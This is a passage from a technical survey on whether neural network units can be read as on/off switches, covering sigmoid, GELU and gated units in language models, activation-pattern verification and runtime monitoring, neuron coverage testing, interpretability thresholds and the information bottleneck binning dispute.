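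Direct measurement is more informative than the bound. In fully connected SiLU networks that were deep and wide enough, the sign-only scores and the full scores led to different predictions for fewer than 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Here too, only the last layer loses its magnitudes, and the earlier layers compute its signs as usual.

### What follows for sigmoid units

Göring and colleagues did not test sigmoid networks, and their definition excludes them. A sigmoid unit's output is always positive, so its sign code contains no information.

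Their suggestion for softplus, to use the sign of z and measure the magnitude from the output at z = 0, can be adapted to the sigmoid:

σ(z) = 0.5 + S · M, where S is the sign of z and M = |σ(z) − 0.5|

Here M lies between 0 and 0.5. It is 0.025 at z = 0.1 and 0.453 at z = 3. If most units are saturated, their M values are all close to 0.5, so ignoring M loses little information.

The tanh results are the closest available evidence for sigmoid networks, because every sigmoid unit can be rewritten as a tanh unit, although the two kinds of network learn differently. These results suggest that a sigmoid network with well-polarised deep units, such as the ones Pretorius trained on MNIST, would keep most of its accuracy if the last layer's magnitudes were random. The CIFAR-10 networks might lose more accuracy because their units were much less polarised.

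An experimenter would have to change the random draws, because the absolute value of a standard normal draw is above 0.5 about 62% of the time, which would push the unit's output below 0 or above 1. Draws between 0 and 0.5 would keep the output in range.

### GELU and SiLU in language models

All the networks in the preprint classified small images, and Göring and colleagues leave language models to future work. No one seems to have replied to the preprint yet, but earlier studies of language models are relevant to the same question.

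A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has a block of hidden units that takes a long list of numbers, the residual stream, as input and adds its output to that list. In older designs, each unit applies an activation function to one weighted sum, as in the image networks. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) studies GELU models of this type.

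In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla makes the claim closest to the sign code, arguing that the signs of individual numbers in a transformer's hidden state carry meaning, while their magnitudes carry confidence. The evidence covers seven models for text, images and sound. Like the vision-transformer result above, this claim is about the hidden state rather than units with an activation function.

For the units themselves, the main question is whether a negative pre-activation means "off". In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) selected the 1% of units in each layer whose pre-activations deviated most from a normal distribution. They set these units' negative pre-activations to zero and left the positive ones unchanged, so the units output zero for negative inputs, as ReLU units do.

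They then tested grammar with pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would be right half the time. The last column shows a control in which they made the same change to 20–50% of the units in each layer, chosen from those whose distributions were closest to a normal curve. They picked the number of units so that the control and the original change worsened the model's general text prediction equally.

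| Model | Unmodified (%) | Most unusual 1% changed (%) | Random 1% changed (%) | 20–50% of ordinary units changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 55.2 | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6 | 54.6 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8 | 78.6 | 84.7 | 82.4 |

In Llama and Mistral, removing the negative side of a few units almost eliminated the models' ability to choose the grammatical sentence. On a second, broader grammar test, accuracy fell by only about 2 to 5 points in the three models, so the damage is concentrated in certain constructions. Making the same change to a random 1% of units had barely any effect. Treating a negative pre-activation as "off" is therefore a good approximation for many individual units but a bad one for a small group.

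Kong and colleagues also flipped the sign of every negative output in the most unusual 2% of units, keeping its magnitude. Perplexity, the effective number of tokens a language model is choosing between, rose from 6.50 to 2,277, far more than when they set the outputs to zero. Flipping an output's sign moves it twice as far as zeroing it does, which may account for part of the difference, but the result fits the view that signs matter.

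Their other main finding suggests that magnitudes matter. They looked for pairs of similar inputs that a unit separates widely. For one GELU unit in Pythia 1.4B, the ten most separated pairs mostly involved grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten, both pre-activations were negative, so only their magnitudes can distinguish the two inputs.

GELU makes this possible because its output varies below zero. At z = −0.75 the output is about −0.17, and at z = −3 it is about −0.004. A unit can therefore be "off" for both words but have a noticeable output for one and almost none for the other. A ReLU unit would output 0 for both.

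How often a unit separates similar inputs with two negative values depends on the model. In the Pythia units that separated similar inputs most strongly, both values were negative in at least 30% of the most separated pairs in every layer but one. In Llama, pairs with opposite signs were more common at all depths.

### Gated units have two signs

Most recent language models use a different kind of unit. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) names Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 as models that use SwiGLU, in which each unit takes two weighted sums of the same input and multiplies them after applying SiLU to the first:

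output = SiLU(g) × u

Here g is the gate's pre-activation and u is the other sum. The GaLU unit of Fiat and colleagues has the same form but uses a hard 0-or-1 gate instead of SiLU. GeGLU, a variant that Google's Gemma models use, replaces SiLU with GELU.

| g | u | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 |
| −5 | 2 | −0.07 |

The unit no longer has a single on/off state. The sign of g shows whether the gate is open, but an open gate can pass a large positive or negative number. The sign of the output doesn't show whether the gate is open, since the output is positive both in the first row, where the gate is open, and in the fourth, where it is nearly closed.

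In their preprint, Göring and colleagues suggest that transformers favour SiLU, GELU and gated units because their outputs are much larger on the positive side, which makes the signs more decisive. This hypothesis is harder to apply to gated units, where only the gate has that asymmetry. The gate's output is multiplied by u, which can have either sign, so the unit's output can be as large on the negative side as on the positive side.

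*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examines the weights of such units in 12 language models. In most units, the weights for g and for u point in nearly perpendicular directions, so the unit responds to two different properties of its input. Together, the two directions can still detect a single concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but an input along (1, 1) is fairly close to both. A unit with these weights gives a strong positive output only when both g and u are positive, which picks out a quarter of the plane instead of half. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking.

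They also found a case where a nearly closed gate has a useful effect. One unit in the last layer of OLMo-7B usually lowers the probability of the word "again" when its output is strongly positive. After a word such as "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, g is slightly negative and u is positive. The unit's output is then slightly negative, which reverses its effect and makes "again" more likely. A ReLU gate would output 0, so the unit would have no effect.

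Gerstner and Schütze present this as the first evidence that negative values of SiLU can play a crucial role in how transformers work. The evidence comes from a single unit, which they chose partly because it looked interpretable, and they describe their interpretation as a possible one. They had not yet tested how removing the negative values affects the model's predictions. Kong and colleagues later did this for other units and found large effects.

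Even the gate's own sign can depend on several unrelated concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the gate weights of one unit in Gemma-2-2B into several components that respond to distinct concepts, including expressions of time, negation and code for graphical interfaces. Text about any of these can change g, so we can't tell from an open gate alone which concept opened it.

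## What can on/off patterns establish about a network's behaviour?

An on/off pattern can be used to prove properties of a ReLU network for every input with that pattern, including untested ones. These inputs form a polytope, a region with flat sides, on which the network is affine. Linear programming, a standard method for maximizing an affine function over a polytope, can therefore find the largest value of each output across the region without checking inputs one by one.

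### What a full pattern proves

Linear programs can show that a ReLU network assigns class A to every input with a given on/off pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, each class score and each unit's z is a linear function of the input. Each unit supplies one constraint, z > 0 if it is on and z ≤ 0 if it is off. Under these constraints, a linear program finds the largest value of another class's score minus the score for A. If this value is negative for every other class, the network assigns A to all inputs with that pattern. Ten classes require nine linear programs. *E-Globe* (2026), which presents a recent verifier (a program that proves statements about networks), uses the same linearity to find the exact optimum among inputs that share a pattern.

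Unlike a ReLU pattern, a thresholded sigmoid pattern doesn't give a formula for the output. Suppose a single unit has z = 2x − 1 and output h, which feeds a score y = 4h − 3. If it is a ReLU unit and it is on, then y = 4(2x − 1) − 3 = 8x − 7. This is at least 0.2 for every x between 0.9 and 1.5, so y is positive there. If it is a sigmoid unit, "on" means only that h is between 0.5 and 1, so y is between −1 and 1 and can be positive or negative.

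| x | ReLU output | y with ReLU | Sigmoid output | y with sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.690 | −0.24 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 0.881 | 0.52 |

Sometimes the bounds on a sigmoid unit's value are enough to settle the sign of the score. If the score were y = 4h − 1.5, an on unit would guarantee a score between 0.5 and 2.5. But the uncertainty grows with the number of units. If 100 sigmoid units feed an output through weights of 1 or −1, knowing which units are on still leaves a range of 50 for the output. Beyond the first layer, the set of inputs with a given sigmoid pattern has curved sides, so linear programming can't describe it exactly.

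### Exact linear models from a trained network

Sudjianto and colleagues use full patterns to rewrite a trained ReLU network as a collection of linear models. Their program, the unwrapper, runs every training example through the network, lists the distinct patterns and calculates the affine function for each. Each model reproduces the network exactly on its region. The table shows the number of models for four small data sets.

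| Data | Training examples | Linear models | Regions with only one example or one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a wave, 1 input | 1,600 | 64 | not given |
| Two concentric circles, 2 inputs | 1,600 | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston house prices, 13 inputs | about 405 | 155 | 52.9% |
| FICO credit records, 35 inputs | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 98.2% |

In the credit data, nearly every person has a separate linear model. The model's weights show exactly how the network's score for that person would respond to a small change in each input, as long as the on/off pattern stays the same. These weights may not apply to a similar person with a different pattern.

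Sudjianto and colleagues tested this by applying local models outside their own regions. For the circles, they measured the chance that a model scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other. For the largest region's model, this chance was 0.74 on the region's 62 examples but 0.50, no better than guessing, across all the training examples.

They consider models of tiny regions unreliable and propose merging them with larger neighbours. They also propose merging neighbouring models that have similar weights. Merging makes the description shorter and easier to read, but a merged model generally no longer matches the network exactly.

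### Partial patterns as specifications

Proving that a network behaves correctly requires a precise statement of what it should do, called a specification. For image classifiers, the usual specification is that the answer stays the same if no pixel of a known image changes by more than a small amount ε. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) point out that this covers very little. The largest ε used for MNIST in a 2021 competition for verifiers was 0.05, but even the two most similar images of any digit differed by much more than that in at least one pixel. Proofs around all the training images would therefore not cover the test images.

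A partial pattern can cover a larger region because it fixes the states of some units and leaves the others free. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and two hidden layers of two units:

- first layer: a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- second layer: c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and d = ReLU(0.1b − 0.5a)
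- scores: c − d for class 1 and d − c for class 2

If the first unit is on and the second is off, then b = 0, c = 0.5a and d = 0, so the network always predicts class 1. Knowing these two on/off states is therefore enough to prove the prediction for every input in that quarter of the plane.

Gopinath and colleagues find such patterns in two ways. The first starts from the full on/off pattern of a single input and drops the requirements on individual units, beginning with the last layer, as long as a solver can still prove that the network gives the desired answer. The second, which is faster, records the patterns of many inputs and fits a decision tree that predicts the answer from whether particular units are on or off.

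| Input (x₁, x₂) | First unit | Second unit | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

The tree yields the pattern (on, off) for class 1 because every example with that pattern belongs to class 1. It does not yield (on, on), because examples of both classes have that pattern. The link between (on, off) and class 1 is only a conjecture until the solver proves it.

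A pattern that fixes the on/off states of fewer units usually matches more inputs. In a small MNIST network with ten layers of ten units, a pattern that fixed all 100 units matched one image of a 9. A pattern for the digit 6 that fixed only 11 units matched 3,904 images.

Gopinath and colleagues also studied a network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network has six layers of 50 units and advises an aircraft whether to turn. One pattern in the fifth layer, for the advice "clear of conflict", matched about 28% of 384,221 known inputs. The proof succeeded only after two rounds of tightening the pattern, so the proven version may match fewer inputs.

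Patterns can also split a difficult proof in two. To show that all inputs in some region lead to "clear of conflict", one can prove that they all have a certain pattern and that every input with that pattern produces that advice. For one safety property, this reduced the proof time from 31 minutes to 7. A direct proof of another property had not succeeded after 12 hours, but a version split into parallel parts took a few hours.

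These proofs are harder than those for full patterns because k free units, each on or off, allow up to 2ᵏ full patterns. Solvers can rule out many of these patterns without checking them individually. Still, *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that many checks of this kind are co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents the current version of the method as an automated tool. Its rules can use on/off states or thresholds on the units' values. The table shows one rule of each type from an MNIST network. Precision is the share of test images matching the rule that the rule gets right, and recall is the share of relevant images that match the rule.

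| Rule | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off states, digit 2 | 94.66 | 18.44 | Ruled out six of nine rival digits at first, ran out of time on three |
| Unit values, digit 5 | 100 | 78.18 | Complete in 15 seconds |

This comparison of bits with values is unfair. The second rule uses the network's last layer, whose ten units appear to be the scores for the ten digits, so it almost restates the answer. Its proof also applies only to images whose pixels and unit values stay within the ranges found among the matching training images, so a test image can satisfy the rule without being covered by the proof.

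### How much of a class one pattern can cover

Geng, Le and colleagues build one pattern for each digit from units in all hidden layers. They choose a level of agreement δ, such as 0.99. The pattern for the digit 1 then marks a unit as on if at least 99% of the training 1s turn it on, and as off if at most 1% do. All other units can be either on or off. Lowering δ adds units to the pattern, so fewer images match all of it. These are the results for the 10,000 MNIST test images.

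| δ | 1s that match the pattern for 1 | Images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 99% | 97% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 84% | 78% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 29% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 11% | 8% | 0 |

With δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that the network outputs 1 for every input that matches the pattern for 1. The paper's abstract reports coverage of 84% of the MNIST data, but that figure is for the digit 1 alone. Marabou and some simple checks also showed that no input can match the patterns of two digits. With δ = 1.00, the pattern for 1 was too loose. Even among inputs within 0.2 of one image, Marabou could rule out only two of the nine wrong digits.

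The proof establishes which answer the network gives, but that answer may be wrong. Random noise that matches the pattern for 1 is also classified as 1. Twenty-four test images match another digit's pattern, and a proof for that pattern would guarantee that the network misclassifies them.

On CIFAR-10, no pattern existed at δ = 1.00, so Geng and colleagues combined looser agreement with a limit on how far each pixel could move from a given image. They tested seven images with known adversarial examples, which are slightly altered copies that the network misclassifies. With δ = 0.90 and pixel changes of up to 0.12, they could rule out one chosen wrong class for three of the seven. This doesn't make the network more robust, because requiring the pattern only excludes altered copies that don't match it.

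Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, increased the coverage by removing constraints that the proof doesn't need. They removed the constraint on one unit at a time, used Marabou to check whether the proof still worked, and restored the constraint if the check failed or took more than five minutes. They applied this method to an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden units.

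| Digit | Units fixed at first | Test images covered (%) | Units fixed at the end | Test images covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 71.51 | 480 | 98.78 |
| 1 | 745 | 70.11 | 491 | 98.59 |
| 4 | 712 | 75.24 | 506 | 97.45 |

For each of these digits, a single proven pattern covers almost all the test images. (The initial coverage for 1s is 70% here but was 84% in the earlier paper, apparently for the same network design and δ.) The procedure took more than 700 calls to the verifier per digit. A faster version based on random sampling took 25 to 33 calls and covered 93–94% of the images.

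In the pattern for 1, the proof holds whether the 533 free units are on or off, but these units still pass their outputs to later layers. As *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, a minimal pattern is therefore different from a circuit, which is a smaller part of a network that can reproduce the network's behaviour.

Network size remains the main obstacle to these proofs. Geng, Wang and colleagues also estimated patterns for VGG-19, an ImageNet network with 8,192 units in its fully connected hidden layers, but no verifier could check them.

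### Warnings about unfamiliar patterns

A runtime monitor checks a network in use and warns when an input produces an unfamiliar pattern. Because it doesn't need a proof, it can work with sigmoid networks and networks too large to verify. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) store the patterns that the training images of each class produce in a chosen layer. When the network classifies a new image, the monitor compares the image's pattern with those stored for the predicted class.

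Requiring an exact match would cause many false alarms, so the monitor can also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few bits. For a layer of 40 units, allowing one different bit makes up to 40 more patterns acceptable for each stored one. This tolerance also lets more unusual inputs through. The data structure that stores the patterns becomes impractical above about 200 units, so for larger layers Cheng and colleagues suggest monitoring only the units that most influence the class score. A monitor works best on late layers, because patterns in early layers are nearly unique and it would flag almost every new image.

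A monitor can also use a threshold other than 0. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) mentions a unit's average value as an option, and *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a later method that uses percentiles. Other monitors record each unit's lowest and highest values during training. If a ReLU unit never exceeded 3 on the training images, such a monitor would raise an alert at an output of 40, whereas an on/off monitor would record only that the unit was on.

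A detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. Geng, Wang and colleagues tested their estimated VGG-19 patterns as a defence against adversarial examples. They generated 100 adversarial examples for each selected image, and the patterns rejected all of them. But on average, each pattern matched only about 40% of the training images in its class, so it would also reject about 60% of ordinary images from that class. The attacks were standard ones, designed only to change the network's answer. An attacker who knew about the defence could also try to preserve the pattern.

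False alarms can outnumber real errors. Suppose a network is 98% accurate and its monitor flags 22% of images, roughly the share of MNIST test images that failed to match their own digit's pattern at δ = 0.99. Even if the monitor caught every mistake, only 2 of every 22 alarms would be for real errors.

*Prophecy* includes a monitor that labels an answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Gopinath and colleagues also extracted rules for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to predict when it would confuse cars and trucks. These rules used unit values instead of on/off states. The published percentages imply that, on the test images, the rule for mistakes caught 4 of 49 mistakes (8%) and wrongly flagged 7 of 100 correct answers (7%), which is hardly better than flagging images at random. The rules were learned from only 48 mistakes, with 263,168 values per image to choose from,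 so the decision tree could easily find coincidences.

### Neuron coverage in software testing

Software testers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. This measure reveals little about a neural network, because nearly the same code runs for every input. In *DeepXplore*, Pei and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares neuron coverage to counting the statements a program has run. The DeepXplore program searches for inputs that make several networks disagree and also raise coverage.

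Pei and colleagues found that neuron coverage varied much more usefully than code coverage. All 10,000 MNIST test images together covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three networks, while the test set for a malware task reached 100%.

However, high coverage can be easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all units. It also reports finding unusual behaviour after coverage had reached 100%.

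Tests can turn on every unit in a network and still leave most first-layer on/off patterns untested. In the four-unit network of Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, the inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) each turn on both first-layer units and a different second-layer unit. With a threshold of 0, these two tests give 100% coverage. But both inputs lie in the quarter of the plane where both first-layer units are on, so the other three quarters remain untested.

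A threshold above zero also makes coverage depend on the scale of ReLU units, which is partly arbitrary. At (4, 3), the last hidden unit outputs 0.2, so it doesn't count as covered with a threshold of 0.25 on the raw output. Rescaling the unit so that it outputs 0.4 would raise coverage without changing the tests or the network's answers. For sigmoid units, the same threshold would count some units as covered even though they are off under the 0.5 rule.

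In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that higher coverage need not reveal more faults. One possible reason is that a search for coverage favours inputs that turn on rarely used units, while the faults may involve combinations of units that are often on. Researchers have since proposed measures that account for each layer and the distribution of unit values. These measures are also disputed, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews one of them.

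Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman describe an alternative that measures which extracted rules a test set exercises. In the four-unit example, the two tests would not exercise the rule for (on, off), even though every unit had been on at least once.

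## What does an on/off description lose or distort?

Two inputs can have the same on/off pattern and still receive different labels from the same network. For example, suppose a network has one input and one hidden unit with activation h. The network's score is h − 1 if the unit is a ReLU and h − 0.75 if it is a sigmoid unit. The network outputs label A when the score is positive and label B when it is negative.

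| Unit | z | State | h | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.5 | on | 0.5 | −0.5 | B |
| ReLU | 2 | on | 2 | 1 | A |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | on | 0.622 | −0.128 | B |
| Sigmoid | 2 | on | 0.881 | 0.131 | A |

The unit is on in every row, but the answer changes at z = 1 in the ReLU network and at z = 1.10 in the sigmoid network. Raising the threshold to 1 for the ReLU unit, or to 0.75 for the sigmoid unit, would make the bit match the answer, but only while the unit feeds a single output. If the ReLU unit also fed a second output with a score of h − 3, its bit would have to change at both 1 and 3, and a bit set by one threshold can't do that.

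As with the trousers and coats earlier, a unit in a later layer can restore the distinction, here by computing ReLU(h − 1).

### Confidence, distance and quantity

Even when a pattern determines the network's answer, it may not determine the network's confidence. Suppose the network above uses σ(score) as its probability for A. With the ReLU unit, that probability is 52% at z = 1.1 and 98% at z = 5, although the pattern and the answer are the same. The sigmoid unit's bit is more informative here. When the unit is on, h lies between 0.5 and 1, so the score lies between −0.25 and 0.25 and the probability between 44% and 56%.

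The pattern also doesn't show how close an input is to the decision boundary, where the answer changes. If z equals the input x, the ReLU network's decision boundary is at x = 1, while the border between its two linear regions is at x = 0. An input of 1.1 is 1.1 from the region border but only 0.1 from the decision boundary. An input of 0.01 is almost on the region border, but it would have to increase by 0.99 to reach the decision boundary. Hanin and Rolnick measured distances to region borders, so the short distances they found don't show that a small change to an input would alter a network's answer.

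An on/off description loses the most when the output is a quantity. Suppose a network predicts a house price as 100,000 + 50,000h, where h is the output of a ReLU unit and is spread evenly between 0 and 4 over the houses that turn the unit on. Someone who knows only that the unit is on can do no better than predict 200,000, with a typical (root mean square) error of about 58,000. Four on/off units that turn on at h = 0, 1, 2 and 3 would divide the range into four steps and reduce the error to about 14,000. Bits can therefore approximate a quantity, but greater precision takes more units. This fits Baluja's finding that narrow networks of two-valued units approximated a smooth surface badly.

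### How the threshold changes what a unit seems to detect

Researchers often label a unit by the images that turn it on, so the label depends on what they count as on. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this kind of labelling for convolutional networks, using photographs labelled with colours, materials, objects and other concepts. Their method gives each unit its own threshold, which the unit's output exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions. It marks the pixels above the threshold and compares them with the pixels that belong to each concept:

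IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one area)

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the intersection over union (IoU) of the unit's area and the concept's area is above 0.04. For example, if each area has 1,000 pixels and they share 80, the IoU is 80/1,920, or about 0.042.

This threshold is far stricter than the ReLU gate. In the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, Agrawal and colleagues found that about 28% of outputs were positive. If the share were the same for the photographs in *Network Dissection*, the threshold would class more than 98% of the positive outputs as off.

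A strict threshold also favours small concepts. If a unit's marked area covers 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 20%, the IoU can't exceed 0.5/20 = 0.025. The unit would fail the test even if every marked pixel belonged to the concept.

Bau and colleagues had human raters check their automatic labels. For AlexNet's fifth layer, the raters accepted 71% of these labels, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. But the raters saw only the image regions with the highest activations, so they could check the labels only against each unit's strongest responses. Bau and colleagues also varied the IoU cut-off, which determines how good a match must be, and found that the ranking of networks stayed the same. The activation threshold is a separate setting that determines which outputs enter the comparison.

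La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, examined the weaker responses. They clustered each unit's nonzero outputs into five ranges, then searched for the combination of up to three concepts that best matched each range. In the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, one unit matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Another matched streets in every range, in increasingly specific settings as its output rose. A label based on the highest outputs would leave out much of what the first unit responds to, but would describe the second reasonably well.

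The next table shows how the five ranges differ. The method also produces generic labels, such as "black or blue or grey", for untrained networks.

| Range of outputs | Average IoU | Units with a generic label (%) | Predictions changed by masking the range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.27 | 93 | 9.7 |
| Second | 0.15 | 37 | 12.9 |
| Third | 0.12 | 1 | 12.3 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0 | 11.6 |
| Highest | 0.09 | 0 | 13.8 |

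The lowest activation range has the highest IoU but the least meaningful labels, because colours cover so much of most photographs that they overlap with almost anything. A high IoU is therefore weak evidence unless the researcher compares it with the IoU from an untrained network.

The last column shows that the network uses outputs from every range. Even masking the lowest outputs, which rarely match a specific concept, changed nearly a tenth of the predictions. The ranges don't contain equal numbers of outputs, so these percentages don't measure how much a single output matters. Masking only the outputs above the threshold from *Network Dissection* changed 12.9% of predictions, which is a large effect for so few outputs.

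La Rosa and colleagues also moved the threshold while keeping a single range. When they lowered it, colours became more common among the labels and objects less common. They argue that the size of the marked area can't fully explain this, because colours and objects cover similar areas on average but their frequencies changed in opposite directions.

Some units, called polysemantic units, respond to unrelated concepts. Earlier work that looked only at the highest outputs found that 31% of units were polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units over all five ranges and put the share at about 85%, which shows that a label from one range is a poor guide to the whole unit. The increase doesn't show that weak responses are more mixed than strong ones, because inspecting five ranges gives a unit five chances to show an unrelated concept. If each range independently had a 31% chance,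 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, of the units would count as polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues caution that judgements about which units are polysemantic are subjective.

An on/off description depends on the choice of units as well as the threshold. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the outputs of AlexNet's fifth layer, replacing each output with a weighted mixture of all of them. The rotation lost no information, since a later layer could undo it exactly, but the number of distinct concepts detected by individual units fell by 80%. Thresholding each unit separately can therefore miss concepts that the layer as a whole still represents.

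### Do networks discard information as they learn?

Researchers studying what a network learns often sort its activation values into intervals, called bins. An on/off description is the coarsest useful case, with two bins. In a dispute over whether networks compress information during training, the choice of bins affected the answer.

The dispute concerns mutual information, which measures how many bits a layer's outputs T reveal about the input X:

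I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X | T)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the input beforehand, and H(X | T) is the uncertainty that remains once T is known. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, estimated the difference between the two throughout training. They trained small tanh networks to sort 4,096 equally likely inputs into two classes. The networks had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. They divided each unit's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins.

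Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed that the layers first gained information about the correct labels and then, in a much longer second phase, lost information about the inputs. They called the second phase compression, attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, and believed it largely explained why deep networks don't overfit.

But the true mutual information in such a network doesn't change. The network has 4,096 = 2¹² inputs, so H(X) is 12 bits. Tanh always rises with z, so for almost all weights two different inputs produce different outputs, if only slightly. The exact outputs therefore identify the input, and the mutual information stays at 12 bits. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out that any measured rise or fall must come from the binning. When they repeated the measurement with smaller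 bins, the curves approached the constant value.

We can see how this happens with a single unit. Let z = wx, where x is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and suppose we sort the outputs into bins of width 0.5.

| Weight w | tanh outputs | Bits, binned | Bits, exact | ReLU outputs | Bits, binned | Bits, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.10, ±0.20 | 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0 | 1.5 |
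| 0.5 | ±0.46, ±0.76 | 2 | 2 | 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | ±0.995, ±0.99999 | 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 3, 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

As the weight grows, the binned value for tanh rises from 1 bit to 2, then falls back to 1 once the unit has saturated and its outputs fill only the two end bins. The unit has become more like a switch, and this appears as lost information in the binned measurement. The ReLU unit actually loses information, because it outputs 0 for both negative inputs, but it loses the same amount at every weight. Its positive outputs move further apart as the weight grows, so its binned value doesn't fall again.

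Saxe, Dapello and Kolchinsky (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, found the same contrast in whole networks. They reproduced the compression phase with tanh, but when they replaced tanh with ReLU, information about the input rose steadily in all the ReLU layers. When they trained on all the examples at once, which removes the randomness of small batches, the tanh networks still compressed about as much. That undermines the claim that random batches cause compression. Some networks that didn't compress still generalised well.

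Their ReLU measurement also has a weakness. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so Saxe and colleagues divided the range from zero to the largest value reached at any time in training into 100 equal bins. If outputs grow during training, the early ones fill only a few bins, which makes the information measured early in training look low. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) instead adjusts the bins to the distribution of the outputs, and reports that fixed bins consistently underestimate compression, including in a ReLU network.

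With equal bins, the binned value also depends on the arbitrary scale of a ReLU unit. In the first row of the table, this value is 0 bits for the ReLU unit. Rescaling the unit by a factor of 10 would change its outputs to 0, 0, 1 and 2 and raise the binned value to 1.5 bits, although the network would compute the same function. The on/off state doesn't depend on the scale, and in this example it gives 1 bit at every weight for both ReLU and tanh.

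Goldfeld and colleagues made the mutual information meaningful by adding a little random noise to every hidden unit's output during both training and measurement. The noise makes outputs that lie very close together hard to tell apart, so the true mutual information can change. It fell when outputs for same-class inputs formed clusters, and the binned values changed in a similar way.

One of their examples shows the clustering in a single tanh unit. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 to the other, and the unit learns a bias of about −2.3w, where w is its weight. When w is 0.2, the outputs are −0.79, −0.58, −0.25 and 0.14, which are easy to tell apart. When w is 2, they are about −1.00, −1.00, −0.99 and 0.89, so the three inputs of the same class give nearly identical outputs.

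Goldfeld and colleagues then tested whether clustering was necessary for good accuracy. In the noisy version of the original tanh network, test accuracy was 97%, and the test loss began to rise late in training while the later layers compressed. When they constrained the weights so that few units saturated, the compression disappeared, test accuracy was 98% and the test loss didn't rise. The result comes from one small network, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a network must compress to generalise.

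Their test on MNIST shows what can be lost with two bins. In a convolutional network with three hidden layers of tanh units, they reduced each output to its sign. The entropy of the sign patterns was about ln(10,000), or 9.21 nats, in every hidden layer and at every stage of training. Nearly every one of 10,000 images therefore had its own pattern, and the patterns showed no compression. Yet in the third layer, the outputs for images of the same digit were clearly closer together than those for different digits, even after one epoch. The binned entropy of most individual units in that layer also fell gradually.

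The count of distinct patterns did not reveal the clustering because it ignores how much the patterns differ. In a layer of 128 units, two images have different patterns whether they disagree on one unit or on 60. A method that measures how many bits match, such as the nearest-neighbour classifiers of He and colleagues, can detect this kind of clustering.

Later work avoided the estimation problem by studying networks whose activations take only a limited number of values, so mutual information can be calculated exactly. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) found that hidden layers gained information early in training with both tanh and ReLU. Of these layers, only the last tanh layer compressed. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2022 account of the theory, also acknowledges that bin size strongly influences the measured information.

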